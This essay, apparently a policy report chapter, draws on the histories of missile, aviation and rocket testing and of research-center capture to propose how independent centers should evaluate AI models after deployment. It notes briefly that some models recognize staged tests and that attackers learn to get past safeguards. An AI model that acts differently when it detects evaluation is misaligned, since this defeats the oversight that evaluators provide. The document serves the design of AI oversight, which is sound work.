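The most useful term to negotiate is what happens if nobody responds to a finding. In 1974 the weapons stayed on alert unless someone acted, so without a response they stayed that way for years. An AI model will likewise go on sale unless someone stops it. The developer could agree beforehand that a finding above the threshold postpones the release until the official decides, for up to seven days. Some developers would refuse, since the order makes the process voluntary. Others might accept a short, predictable delay to avoid a forced withdrawal like Anthropic's in June 2026.

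The second channel should lead to the head of the sponsoring agency and to cleared staff on the congressional committees that oversee it. A center can't spend federal money on lobbying, but it can give a committee facts that the committee has asked for. The committees could make a standing request for any finding above the threshold that goes unanswered for a set number of days. The agreement with the developer has to permit this disclosure, because the finding will contain company secrets. If the second team's tests bring the score back below the threshold, the center should report the new result the same day to everyone who got the first call.

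## Keep testing after a system is in service

A test before release covers a system only as it was at the time. Afterward, parts age, operators change how they use the system, and opponents adapt. For a few systems, the government therefore keeps a standing evaluator, a center that keeps testing for as long as the system is in use and reports to an official who must regularly make the same decision. A commander who plans missile targets every year needs current reliability figures, so the evaluator doesn't have to fight for attention as Sandia's engineers did.

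### APL and the Navy's missiles

In 1957 the Navy asked APL to plan and run tests of Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile. APL's analysis was supposed to end after the first five submarines, according to Watson's *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department*. But new problems appeared once the submarines were on patrol, and Defense Department officials wondered whether crews knew their own position accurately enough to hit a target. APL evaluated its first patrol in November 1962. In 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a yearly assessment of strategic nuclear weapons by the commanders who would have to use them, and APL began preparing the Navy's reports the next year.

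Testing starts before a submarine goes on patrol. After construction or an overhaul, the crew works through simulated countdowns, many with faults the testers inserted, and finally launches a missile. APL sends up to 14 professional staff and reports within two weeks, in time for the Navy to decide whether to certify the submarine (Gibson, Coleman and colleagues, 1998, *Current SSD Programs*).

On patrol, the crew regularly runs tests that resemble a real countdown, with safeguards in place. APL checks the records for faults afterward. It also picks some patrols at random for closer study and goes over the findings with the crew.

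The most realistic test comes without notice. The Navy recalls a randomly chosen submarine from patrol, and testers pick two or more of its missiles at random and fit them with instruments. The submarine then returns to sea as if on patrol. At a random time, the command in charge of nuclear forces sends an exercise launch order over its normal communication links, and the crew fires the missiles by wartime procedure. Two or three submarines go through this test each year, according to *The Fleet Ballistic Missile Strategic Weapon System* (Gibson and Yanek, 2011).

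Random selection keeps anyone from picking the best missiles for the test. The test still isn't fully realistic, because the recall warns the crew that a launch is coming. The Navy has run only one test that went from a submarine launch to a nuclear explosion, in 1962.

Serious flaws can turn up after a system enters service. The Poseidon missile entered service in March 1971, and test launches in 1973 exposed operational faults, according to Spaceline's *Poseidon Fact Sheet*, an unofficial history. The Navy had to modify deployed missiles as their submarines returned to port.

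### How much a few flights can show

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, counts 23 flights of the life-extended Trident II missile between 2018 and 2022, or fewer than five a year. By the rule of three, the Navy would need 60 flights without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 5%, which would take 13 years at that pace.

APL tries to get more information from each flight. *The Systems Analysis, Test, and Evaluation of Strategic Systems* (Levy, 2005) explains that planners first decide how precisely they need to know the missile's performance, which is a separate question from how good that performance should be. They then choose the number of tests and the instruments that will give that precision.

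For accuracy, APL measures the separate errors that make a missile miss, such as drift in the gyroscopes that guide it. In simplified form, the miss on one flight is

*m* = *s*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + …

where each *e* is the size of one error and each *s* is how strongly that error matters on that trajectory. Engineers can calculate *s* from physics. The statistics that describe *e* are the same for every flight, so APL can combine flights to different targets and predict the accuracy of a flight that nobody has tested. If one flight measures the average drift to within 10 units, 25 flights measure it to within about 2, because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of flights.

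APL invented a tracking system called SATRACK to measure the errors. A device on the missile relays signals from GPS satellites to ground stations and ships, and analysts reconstruct the flight afterward. By 2005 they had processed more than 180 flights this way.

This helps less with reliability, because a rare failure may never occur in the measured flights. Levy also warns that simulations by themselves provide "no new information". They can extend test results, but the tests are still necessary.

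The Navy's public figures aren't enough to estimate how reliable Trident II is. Strategic Systems Programs, the Navy office that develops and supports the missiles, announced after four flights in September 2025 that Trident II had reached 197 successful test launches. A reliability estimate also needs the number of failures, which that total leaves out. Launches from British submarines failed in 2016 and 2024.

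### What separates APL from the missile's builders

APL gives its technical findings to Strategic Systems Programs and its contractors, who can fix the problems. But the yearly performance estimates go to the submarine fleet's commanders, who pass them to US Strategic Command for use in planning targets. Strategic Systems Programs doesn't have to agree with the estimates before they go out. Levy says this reporting line is why APL's work counts as independent of the developer.

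The funding is less independent. Strategic Systems Programs sponsors the evaluation, which took about 220 staff-years in 2005, and APL depends heavily on the Navy. The Washington Times (2022) reported a $4.4 billion Navy contract, part of work that could total $10.6 billion through 2027 and includes testing strategic systems. A sponsor can also end such work, as the Pentagon did with IDA's analysis of weapons tests.

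APL has also worked on design. In the early years its engineers invented a steerable rocket nozzle that Polaris used, and in 1963 they redesigned the controls that keep a submarine hovering at its launch depth. For decades after that, they mostly did testing. More recently, as the contractors lost experienced designers, the Navy asked APL to help earlier in the design of new systems. Gibson and Yanek present this as a good use of what APL has learned, and it probably is. But it also means that APL will someday evaluate systems it helped design, the same problem MITRE had with SAGE.

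Nearly everything public about the program was written by APL staff in APL's journal. The best outside support is GAO's 1990 audit, *Fleet Ballistic Missile Program*, which listed "independent internal evaluation" among the reasons for the program's success. GAO gave equal credit to steady funding and to managers who stayed in their jobs, so testing can't explain all of that success.

### Could an enemy find the submarines?

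A reliable missile is no use if an enemy can sink the submarine before it launches. In 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, proposed a separate budget for studying whether the Soviet Union could find American missile submarines. The Navy already had experts on finding submarines, but they worked on hunting Soviet ones. Foster worried that if the same people did both jobs, one job would suffer, and he expected two groups to compete and do better work.

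APL got the technical lead. Holmboe and Seymour write in *APL's Submarine Security Program* that the team was told to leave "no stone unturned" and to ask what the laws of physics allow instead of what spies had seen the Soviets do. For each possible way of detecting a submarine, the team listed what it didn't know, ran experiments to find out, and estimated whether the method could threaten one submarine or the whole fleet. APL worked on countermeasures or new tactics when the danger looked real. Otherwise, the team wrote up the result and could reopen the question when technology changed.

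Many of the experiments had to happen at sea. APL towed superconducting magnetic sensors and long chains of instruments that recorded temperature, salinity (through the water's conductivity) and flow. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, oversaw the program.

The separation Foster wanted only partly lasted. In the 1980s APL also began supporting programs to find enemy submarines, and from 1985 it led the development of equipment to counter the threats it had identified. Both made technical sense because the physics is the same, but a group that finds a threat can now win more work by offering to fix it. Outsiders can't tell whether this has affected APL's judgment. McHugh, a Navy captain, writes that most of the studies' results, and even their topics, remain highly classified. The work continues, and Johns Hopkins APL's *Submarine Survivability Program* describes similar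 studies for attack submarines.

### The risk ratio in aviation

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on simulation to judge it because nobody can test it by flying airliners at each other thousands of times. MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory helped develop TCAS and analyze its safety. Congress required it on large airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986.

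The simulations start with an encounter model, a statistical description of how two aircraft move in the last minute or so before they pass each other. Lincoln built one in 2008 from months of recordings by more than 100 radars. A computer draws many encounters from the model and runs each one twice, with and without TCAS. Analysts count a near collision when the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it.

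Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near collisions without TCAS and 360 with it. The risk ratio is 0.18. Analysts then check how many of the 360 would have passed safely if the pilots had received no instructions. If 60 would have, TCAS prevented 1,700 near collisions and caused 60. Pilots and regulators care about how many TCAS caused, which the ratio alone doesn't show.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, limits the risk ratio in its standard for these systems. The ratio may not exceed 0.18 if the other aircraft has no such system, 0.32 if it has one but its pilot doesn't follow the instructions, and 0.04 if both pilots follow them. The standard also specifies the encounter model and how quickly pilots react, so different manufacturers calculate the same thing.

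Simulations that assume a standard pilot cannot show what real pilots will do when they get a collision warning. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of Lincoln reported how pilots near Boston responded when TCAS told them to climb. Only 13% reacted as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed, and about a quarter moved the wrong way, some perhaps because they could see the other plane.

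Faults found in testing also have to be fixed. By 2000 European researchers had found that TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, sometimes failed to reverse its instructions when one pilot did the opposite. This happened over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, when one crew followed a controller's order to descend although TCAS was instructing it to climb. Two aircraft collided and 71 people died. The corrected version became a US standard in 2008, and Europe gave airlines until December 2015 to install it on existing aircraft, fifteen years after the researchers had found the fault.

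The FAA's newer system, ACAS X, was developed largely at Lincoln. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand, but for ACAS X they give a computer numerical penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts, and it calculates the best instruction for each situation. Mykel Kochenderfer, Jessica Holland and James Chryssanthacopoulos reported in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that ACAS X did better than TCAS in simulations on both safety and alerts. RTCA, which writes avionics standards, published one for the airliner version in 2018.

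The risk ratio for ACAS X depends on the version, the other aircraft and the encounter model. For small drones, which have their own version, the standards body ASTM set limits of 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 against those that don't. The people who grade ACAS X use a different encounter model from the one used to design it. If they used the same one, a mistake in it would make the system worse, and the damage would not show up in the tests.

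### Checking rockets before each launch

The Aerospace Corporation assesses each rocket for a national-security launch separately. Its engineers review design changes, manufacturing records and test results, and run their own calculations of the flight. Aerospace then tells the military whether it considers the rocket ready, and a commander decides whether to launch.

In the 1990s the Air Force cut back this kind of checking to save money, expecting contractors with good records to police themselves. Between August 1998 and May 1999, six American launches failed. Three were commercial. The other three were Titan IVs carrying military or intelligence satellites, and their loss cost the government more than $3 billion.

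President Clinton ordered an inquiry, which became known as the Broad Area Review. Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, led it. The panel blamed engineering and workmanship errors and unclear responsibility, and it wanted more government engineering and a stronger role for Aerospace. Welch had ties to the system he wanted to strengthen, since he was also president of IDA, which runs research centers of its own. But the Air Force accepted the diagnosis and restored much of the checking.

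It's less clear that the cuts caused the failures. One of the first 24 Titan IVs failed, in 1993, and then the next three all failed. If the true failure rate had stayed at 1 in 24, the chance of three failures in a row would be about 1 in 14,000 (24<sup>3</sup> = 13,824), so something had probably changed.

The timing of the failures fits the cuts in oversight only loosely. Titan IV flew 17 times from 1994 to May 1998 without a failure, while the Air Force was already reducing oversight. Defenders of the panel can answer that rockets take years to build, so bad work shows up late. The commercial failures are harder to explain by the cuts, because the Air Force hadn't been responsible for checking those rockets. Two of the three were the first two flights of the Delta III, a new design, and early flights of new designs often fail. Companies were also merging and losing experienced staff,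 which could have hurt both government and commercial launches.

The individual accidents are better evidence. In April 1999 a Titan IV left a Milstar communications satellite in a useless orbit because someone had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 into the upper stage's software. Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer, explains in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004) that the independent software check had used default values instead of the ones for that flight. The program office had nobody working full time on that software, which it considered mature. An evaluator who tested the real file would very likely have caught the error. The other two Titans failed because of damaged wiring and a connector wrapped too tightly in tape, both of which a reviewer reading records could easily have missed.

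All 12 remaining Titan IVs succeeded, but this doesn't prove that the new checks worked, because even at the old failure rate the chance of 12 successes in a row was about 60%. The cuts probably contributed to the Milstar loss and may have contributed to the others. Verification can be justified without proving more than that. If a check costs $30 million (an invented figure) and a failed launch costs $1 billion, the check pays for itself if it lowers the chance of failure by three percentage points.

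### What carries over to AI models

Trident II has been in service since 1990, so APL can combine results from decades of flights. A frontier model may be on sale for only a few months before its successor arrives, and the developer can change its safeguards or the tools it can use without changing the model's name. APL also has an equation that predicts how a gyroscope's behavior in one setting carries over to another, but no one has an equivalent for AI models. Most test results therefore lose value quickly. A standing evaluator for AI should expect to keep its staff, secure computers and collection of attack methods, but to replace its test results.

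A yearly report would also be too slow, because at the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year.

Millions of people use these models, so there are many real sessions to sample. The developer could give the evaluator a random sample, with personal details removed, much as APL gets the records of patrols. The evaluator could use it to build something like an encounter model and run the same requests with and without a safeguard. It should count both the harmful requests that get through and the legitimate work that the safeguard blocks, such as a hospital's attempt to fix its own network.

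But unlike pilots, who don't try to collide, attackers look for requests that the safeguard misses. A safeguard's risk ratio will get worse as people learn to beat it, so the ratio should be dated and measured again by a new red team. The ratio also doesn't measure the number of attempts. If a safeguard stops 90% of harmful attempts but a model's popularity brings 20 times as many, twice as many get through as when there were fewer attempts and no safeguard.

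Because some models recognize staged tests, evaluators should also run surprise tests on randomly chosen live deployments whenever they can do so without causing harm.

If a staff-year costs $300,000, APL's 220 staff-years would cost $66 million a year, more than six times CAISI's budget. An AI evaluator could start with far fewer staff and cover only one or two developers, but it couldn't give every model the attention that the Navy gives Trident.

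### When to test again

The agreement between the sponsor, the center and the developer should list the events that require a new test, so that nobody has to argue about each one. The deadlines below are proposals, and a center should adjust them after a few rounds.

| Event | What to test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New version, further training or weaker safeguards | The full set for the risks that the change could affect | Before the change reaches users |
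| Access to new tools or to a sensitive network | What the model can do with that access | Before access begins |
| A new way around the safeguards | Whether it works, and how much it helps an attacker | 3 days |
| A serious incident or near miss | The behavior involved, and why earlier tests missed it | First findings in 7 days |
| A large change in who uses the model or for what | Whether the old tests still resemble real use | 30 days |
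| None of these | A random selection of tests, without notice | Every 3 months |

The developer will know about most of these events first, so it has to agree to report them. The center should also watch public sources and accept reports from users, because a developer has some incentive to dismiss a change as too small to report.

### Who may stop deployment

An AI evaluator shouldn't have the final say on whether a system stays in service, just as Aerospace doesn't launch rockets or cancel launches and APL doesn't decide where to aim missiles. The government or the developer should weigh a risk against the harm of shutting down a widely used service. A center that could order a shutdown would face heavy pressure over every finding.

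An agency can let the official who approved a model's use suspend it at any time, and require that official to decide in writing within two days if the center recommends suspension. If the official doesn't answer, the agency stops using the function in question until someone decides. This needs no new law, because an agency can always stop using a product.

When anyone outside the government uses the system, there is no license for the government to withdraw, so the developer would have to agree to a pause by contract, as it would before a release. A finding above a set threshold could suspend the dangerous function for up to three days while a named executive and a named official review the evidence. After that, the developer decides what to do, unless the government uses a power it already has, such as export controls. If a developer refuses these terms, the center should say in its reports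 that nobody has agreed to act on its findings.

The suspension should be as narrow as the danger allows. The developer could turn off one tool, limit it to vetted customers or return users to the previous version, which it should keep ready, rather than withdraw a whole model, as Anthropic had to in June. It can make these changes for all its users within hours, while the Navy had to wait for the Poseidon submarines to return to port.

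None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies. Such a model can be reliably stopped only before release, so the center should require stronger evidence at that stage, including tests by people who have removed the safeguards.

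## Protect the analysis from sponsors and funders

A center that tests a system throughout its service life depends on the same sponsor the whole time. The sponsor decides what to study, whose work to renew and who sees the evidence, so analysts who want to keep their jobs soon learn which findings it prefers. As a result, the sponsor rarely has to order anyone to change a finding.

### How capture works

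A sponsor can get a convenient answer from honest analysts by choosing the question. An agency that wants to adopt an AI model could ask a center whether the model makes fewer mistakes than the previous one, and never ask what would happen if someone stole the new model. The center's answer could be correct and still leave the agency unaware of the largest risk.

Contract renewals can bias a whole body of research just as quietly. Suppose a safeguard stops 60% of attacks, and 20 teams estimate that figure. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the sponsor renews only the 10 teams with the highest estimates, those teams will average about 68%, because the upper half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the estimates differ because of the teams' outlooks rather than luck, the renewed teams will be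 about 8 points too high again next year, and the sponsor will no longer have the more skeptical teams under contract.

Agencies and AI companies can put pressure on individual analysts by controlling their access to information. An agency may decide that an analyst who embarrassed it no longer needs to see its secrets, and an AI company can similarly withhold its data. Analysts may also worry about their careers. Someone who assesses a developer's model this year may hope to work for that developer next year at several times the salary, and managers inside a center tend to promote people whose projects bring in money.

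Sponsor influence is hardest to detect when analysts act on what they expect the sponsor to want. If an analyst drops an option because the sponsor would hate it, no one has given an order and there is no record of the missing option. Sandia's managers did something similar when they toned down their last letter about the SRAM missile.

Capture can make risks look larger as well as smaller. The Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles supported its case for more weapons, and an agency that wants control over AI models could welcome exaggerated findings about their danger.

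### What Viet Cong prisoners told RAND

In April 1964 the Pentagon's office of international security affairs asked RAND to find out why people fought for the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in South Vietnam. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, political scientists working as RAND consultants, ran the study in Saigon with a team of Vietnamese interviewers. Between July and December they questioned 145 prisoners, defectors and suspects, some for as long as 25 hours.

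*Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* (Donnell, Pauker and Zasloff, 1965) described the Viet Cong as disciplined and committed. Older members saw the war as a continuation of the fight for independence from France. Many younger members had joined because of injustice in their villages, a lack of schools and jobs, or a wish to avoid the government's draft. Morale generally seemed to be rising. Most defectors had left because they couldn't bear the hardship or the separation from their families, and many still felt guilty about it. The prisoners didn't expect a military victory, but they thought they could outlast the other side.

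Donnell and Zasloff briefed the US ambassador and General William Westmoreland, the American commander, in December 1964, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other officials in Washington the next month. *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010) discusses a history of RAND's Vietnam work by one of its former interviewers. By that account, the military leaders in Saigon mostly sat in stunned silence. Defense Secretary McNamara shared the researchers' pessimism, but the study gave President Johnson no workable alternative to escalation. The written report came out in March 1965, the month the first American ground combat troops landed.

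At least one senior official did use the study. In a memo in the summer of 1965, George Ball, the under secretary of state, cited it as evidence that the Viet Cong were deeply committed and that South Vietnam was politically "a lost cause", but he lost the argument. Famous Trials reproduces the memo, which is in the Pentagon Papers.

Donnell and Zasloff warned in their report that the available data "do not permit firm conclusions" about whether bombing drove peasants to join the Viet Cong, although later accounts often credit them with showing that it did. They relayed the insurgents' claim that ten people rose up for every innocent peasant killed, and explained why peasants in bombed areas found it hard to leave. They may have made the stronger claim in person.

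### A more welcome answer about bombing

Guy Pauker, the RAND manager who had written the first report with Donnell and Zasloff, wanted the next phase to look for the Viet Cong's weaknesses. This was a legitimate aim for a country at war, but it made the study much more likely to produce advice on how to fight than to raise doubts about whether the war could succeed. Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union, took over the project.

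After a few months of interviews, Gouré reported that the evidence contained no case of someone joining the insurgency directly because of bombing or shelling. As Martini and colleagues recount, RAND's research budget for Vietnam then grew from $100,000 to $1 million almost overnight, and much of the new money came from the Air Force. This suggests that welcome findings helped RAND get funding. It doesn't show that Air Force money shaped the findings, since Gouré's first findings came before the money and his 1966 report lists two other Pentagon offices as its sponsors.

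*Some Findings of the Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Study* (Gouré, Russo and Scott, 1966) draws on about 450 interviews from 1965. The researchers found that military pressure was hurting Viet Cong morale and that the interviews showed no widespread hatred of the Americans or the South Vietnamese government over air and artillery attacks. They also found that villagers who were warned of an attack tended to blame the Viet Cong for attracting it. The researchers recommended even greater use of aircraft to find the enemy and cut off its movements.

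They also included caveats that an enthusiastic reader could easily skip. The interviews weren't a statistical sample and couldn't show how the war was going, and the Viet Cong organization was still largely intact.

The claim about villagers was especially weak because the team could interview only people in government hands. Only 47 of the 450 interviewed were refugees. Suppose a bombing raid leads 100 villagers to join the Viet Cong and 100 others to flee to government territory. If interviewers reach half the refugees but only 1 in 20 of the new recruits, they will interview 50 refugees and 5 recruits. They could easily conclude that bombing mostly drives people toward the government, even though equal numbers went to each side.

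Captives also had reasons to please their captors. Donnell and colleagues had noticed defectors telling stories to win favor with the government and the Americans. Their own study had the same problem, but prisoners gained little by telling an American team that they believed in the revolution, so the first study's main finding is more credible than reports that American weapons were working well.

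### How RAND corrected itself

Many RAND researchers objected to Gouré's methods, his conclusions or both, and RAND eventually removed him as head of the project. Konrad Kellen, who more or less succeeded him, later called Gouré "extremely partisan" in an interview that Gladwell plays in *Saigon, 1965*. Kellen's own reports for RAND emphasized what held the enemy's forces together. In October 1967, two other RAND reports used the project's interviews to study herbicide spraying of crops and concluded that it hurt villagers far more than the Viet Cong. Anthony Russo, one of Gouré's coauthors from 1966, wrote one of the two reports.

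RAND deserves some credit for employing the critics and keeping the interviews in a form they could use. When it reissued Gouré's report in 1975, it added a foreword acknowledging "substantive disagreement" among its researchers. But Gouré had been briefing officials in Saigon and Washington long before then, and anyone who read only his report wouldn't have known that colleagues disagreed.

It's hard to tell how much of this was capture. Gouré seems to have believed his conclusions, and the war had changed between the two studies. RAND had destroyed much of its internal correspondence from the period before it commissioned its history, so the best evidence about motives comes from interviews held decades later. The effect on policy was probably small. Marilyn Young, one of the historians in the roundtable, concludes that officials from Kennedy's administration to Nixon's already knew or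 could easily have learned what was wrong, and that knowing made no difference.

### The Pentagon cancels IDA's work on weapons tests

In 2025 the Pentagon openly used its power as a sponsor. Its operational testing office, DOT&E, had long relied on a research center at IDA to provide technical experts and manage its test data. On May 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and end all contractor support. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, IDA then received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. Norton Schwartz, IDA's president, told employees that the loss affected the whole institute and that IDA could no longer afford its current staff.

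Press accounts put DOT&E's earlier civilian staff at 94 or 118. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported 126 authorized positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, about four-fifths of the office's budget. The military services run their own tests, so some duplication was real. But Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it didn't trust the services' accounts of how well their weapons worked, and checking those accounts independently requires repeating some of the services' work.

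Critics included people from the president's party. Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, didn't think 30 people could do everything the law requires of it. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to reversing congressional policy.

The watchdog group POGO objects in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the office stopped overseeing 99 programs, including the Army's new rifle. GAO reports a slightly smaller drop, from 265 programs in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the dropped programs had been canceled or merged, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per civilian employee rose from about 2.5 to almost 6.

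Congress has pushed back with limited success. The defense authorization act for 2026 required the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job and pay for support from research centers. Bloomberg (2026) reported that appropriators also ordered Hegseth to explain the cuts within two months of their spending bill becoming law. By May 2026 the Pentagon hadn't provided a justification or the analysis Congress had required, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

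The office has recovered a little. Positions in GAO's breakdown total 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The office's acting head wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had "continued its mission" of providing independent evaluations. But Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that by August the office had taken all its annual reports off its public website.

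Hegseth's stated reasons don't suggest that he was punishing IDA for a particular finding. But whatever his motive, other centers can see that a sponsor can end decades of work in a week, and a cautious manager may avoid giving a sponsor a reason to do so.

### One day's notice for the list of software flaws

MITRE faced a similar funding threat that spring. Since 1999 it has run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, a public list that gives each known software flaw its own number. Companies and governments around the world use the numbers to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. On April 15, 2025, a MITRE vice president warned the program's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA, which funded the program, extended the contract at the last moment for 11 months.

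The program depended on one agency's signature, and here too no unwelcome finding was involved. Several board members announced a new nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, because they thought a list that the whole world uses shouldn't rely on a single government. A center that tests AI models for cyber skill could face the same problem. If its funding lapsed for a month, it could miss an entire review of a covered model.

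### RAND's private money for AI research

Money from outside the government makes a center less dependent on its sponsor but can make it dependent on the outside funder. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biological security. The foundation, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had worried for years that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

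Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft President Biden's October executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the government about the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. Critics saw a foundation using a trusted research organization to get its own priorities into federal policy. Moskovitz had also been an early investor in Anthropic, which would have to follow the rules but might do so more easily than smaller competitors.

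The objections reached Congress the same month. Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that much of the field's work cited itself and hadn't gone through serious peer review, and they wanted an open competition for the money. Press reports identified RAND, which the letter didn't name, as the organization NIST had in mind.

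RAND confirmed that its staff had helped with the order and defended this as its ordinary work of advising policymakers. It says its donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. RAND's red-team study of biological attacks gives some support to this claim. The study came out in January 2024, while this money was arriving, and found no significant help from AI models, a result that a foundation worried about AI catastrophes is very unlikely to have asked for.

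That answers the cruder accusation, that a donor paid for conclusions, but it is less useful for judging how subjects and people were chosen. Jason Matheny had worked on catastrophic risks long before he became RAND's president in 2022, so the foundation didn't need to change his mind. A donor can shape a field by funding people who already share its concerns, like the sponsor that renews the 10 most optimistic teams. The grants were less than 5% of RAND's yearly revenue, but probably a much larger share of its budget for AI research.

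Matheny had also been one of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's board. He left that position in December 2023 to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work. That was the right decision, but it would have been better to leave before RAND advised on rules for Anthropic.

### When the company pays the evaluator

An evaluator paid by an AI company has a sharper conflict of interest than one funded by a foundation, because the company wants a particular product to pass. A foundation may favor a general conclusion about AI, but it usually doesn't lose a sale when one model does badly. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also test models, so the Federation of American Scientists overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the developers or by evaluators the developers chose.

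An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Factories there had to hire their own auditors to measure pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the state instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their measurements. Later it also paid them more for accuracy. Esther Duflo and three other economists reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and that the factories then polluted less.

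The researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't say how much each one helped. A second team can also measure smoke from the same chimney more easily than it can repeat months of work on an AI model. The result is still good evidence for having someone other than the developer assign and pay evaluators. METR refuses payment, but this solves only part of the problem because the company still decides what METR can see.

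### Testing the remedies

People usually propose a few protections against capture. None of them would have helped in all of these cases.

| Remedy | Where it would probably have helped | Where it would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| Several sponsors | MITRE's list of flaws, which depended on one agency | IDA, which had other sponsors, but none of them paid for this work |
| Money for work the center chooses | Vietnam, where it could have paid a skeptic to recheck Gouré's interviews | IDA, because it couldn't have replaced the lost funding |
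| Outside peer review | Vietnam, where reviewers could have spotted the missing recruits | IDA and MITRE, because the quality of their work wasn't the issue |
| A route to Congress | IDA, where Congress ordered more funding and an explanation | MITRE, which had one day |
| Disclosure of funders | RAND's AI research | Vietnam, where the report already named its sponsors |
| Fixed terms | MITRE, if the contract had required early notice | IDA, because the sponsor could cancel tasks before the agreement ended |

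A center should count sponsors for each team, not for the whole organization. The Institute for Defense Analyses looked diversified from outside, but most of the people who analyzed weapons tests probably couldn't have moved to another sponsor's budget within a week. An AI team funded equally by the Treasury, CISA and the Energy Department could survive losing any one of them. But all three answer to the president, so this arrangement would protect the team much better from a single agency than from the White House.

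Private donations could fill some of that gap if no donor pays for too much. Gallo describes an Energy Department rule that requires an in-depth review when work for outsiders exceeds 20% of a science laboratory's operating budget. The rule exists to keep laboratories focused on the department's needs. A sponsor could similarly limit any one donor's share of an AI team's budget. The center should publish each donor's name, the amount, the share of the team's budget, and any large investment the donor has in an AI company. It should refuse money for AI evaluations from the developers it evaluates.

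Peer review works only if the reviewers don't depend on the project. The center's head could choose two cleared reviewers from outside the center, without giving the sponsor a veto, and send their comments to the official along with the study. Gouré's audience would then have learned of the disagreement at the first briefing. In a 30-day review of a model, the reviewers could check the plan in advance and take two days to read the result.

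An entirely separate group can be even more useful. In 1966 the Jason group, academic scientists who advised the Pentagon through IDA, concluded that bombing North Vietnam had no measurable effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. Martini and colleagues count this finding among the challenges to Gouré, although his interviews mostly concerned bombing in the South. The Jason scientists had university jobs to go back to, so they had little to lose by disappointing the Air Force.

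A sponsoring agreement can last five years, but it offers less protection than that suggests because federal contracts normally let the government stop work whenever it chooses. Sponsors should therefore agree to give 90 days' notice before ending safety work, to tell the congressional committees at the same time, and to pay for another six months so the center can finish its reports and hand over its data. For a team of 40 at $300,000 per staff-year, those six months would cost $6 million, which Congress would have to provide. A determined administration could still break the arrangement, though it would have to do so publicly.

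An AI center should also keep a second copy of its results with another agency, so that others can keep working if its contract is canceled. When the Pentagon stopped IDA's work, Pentagon testers lost access to the test results that IDA managed. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository.

### Enough experts to judge the advice

In 1962, President Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, led a review of the government's growing reliance on research contractors. Its members included McNamara, who was then bringing RAND analysts into the Pentagon. The Bell Report accepted that the government needed contractors but insisted that officials decide what work to do and judge the results themselves. To do that, agencies needed skilled scientists of their own. The report found that the government had been losing such people, partly because contractors paid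 better and gave them more interesting problems. It recommended higher salaries and more challenging work for those who stayed.

This advice clearly applies to DOT&E, which lost its contractor and most of its own experts at the same time. Its remaining staff told GAO they had to oversee programs in fields they didn't know. CAISI's losses pose the same danger for AI. Officials who can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one have to trust whoever sounds most confident or gives the most convenient answer.

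In-house experts are a better defense against a contractor's bias than against the sponsor's own wishes. McNamara, for example, had plenty of expert advice on Vietnam. Experts can ask why a contractor's study left out an option, and they are harder to fool with a weak sample.

GAO's reviews are another check, but they have mostly covered procedures. Its 2019 review covered conflict-of-interest rules. In 2022 it recommended that the Pentagon offices sponsoring FFRDCs report annually on the centers' performance. In a 2024 review of Homeland Security's centers, which Gallo also describes, GAO faulted the department for relying on incomplete surveys of the officials who use the centers' work. Better surveys would help with late or careless work. But a sponsor that judges a center mainly by customer satisfaction will encourage the deference it should worry about.

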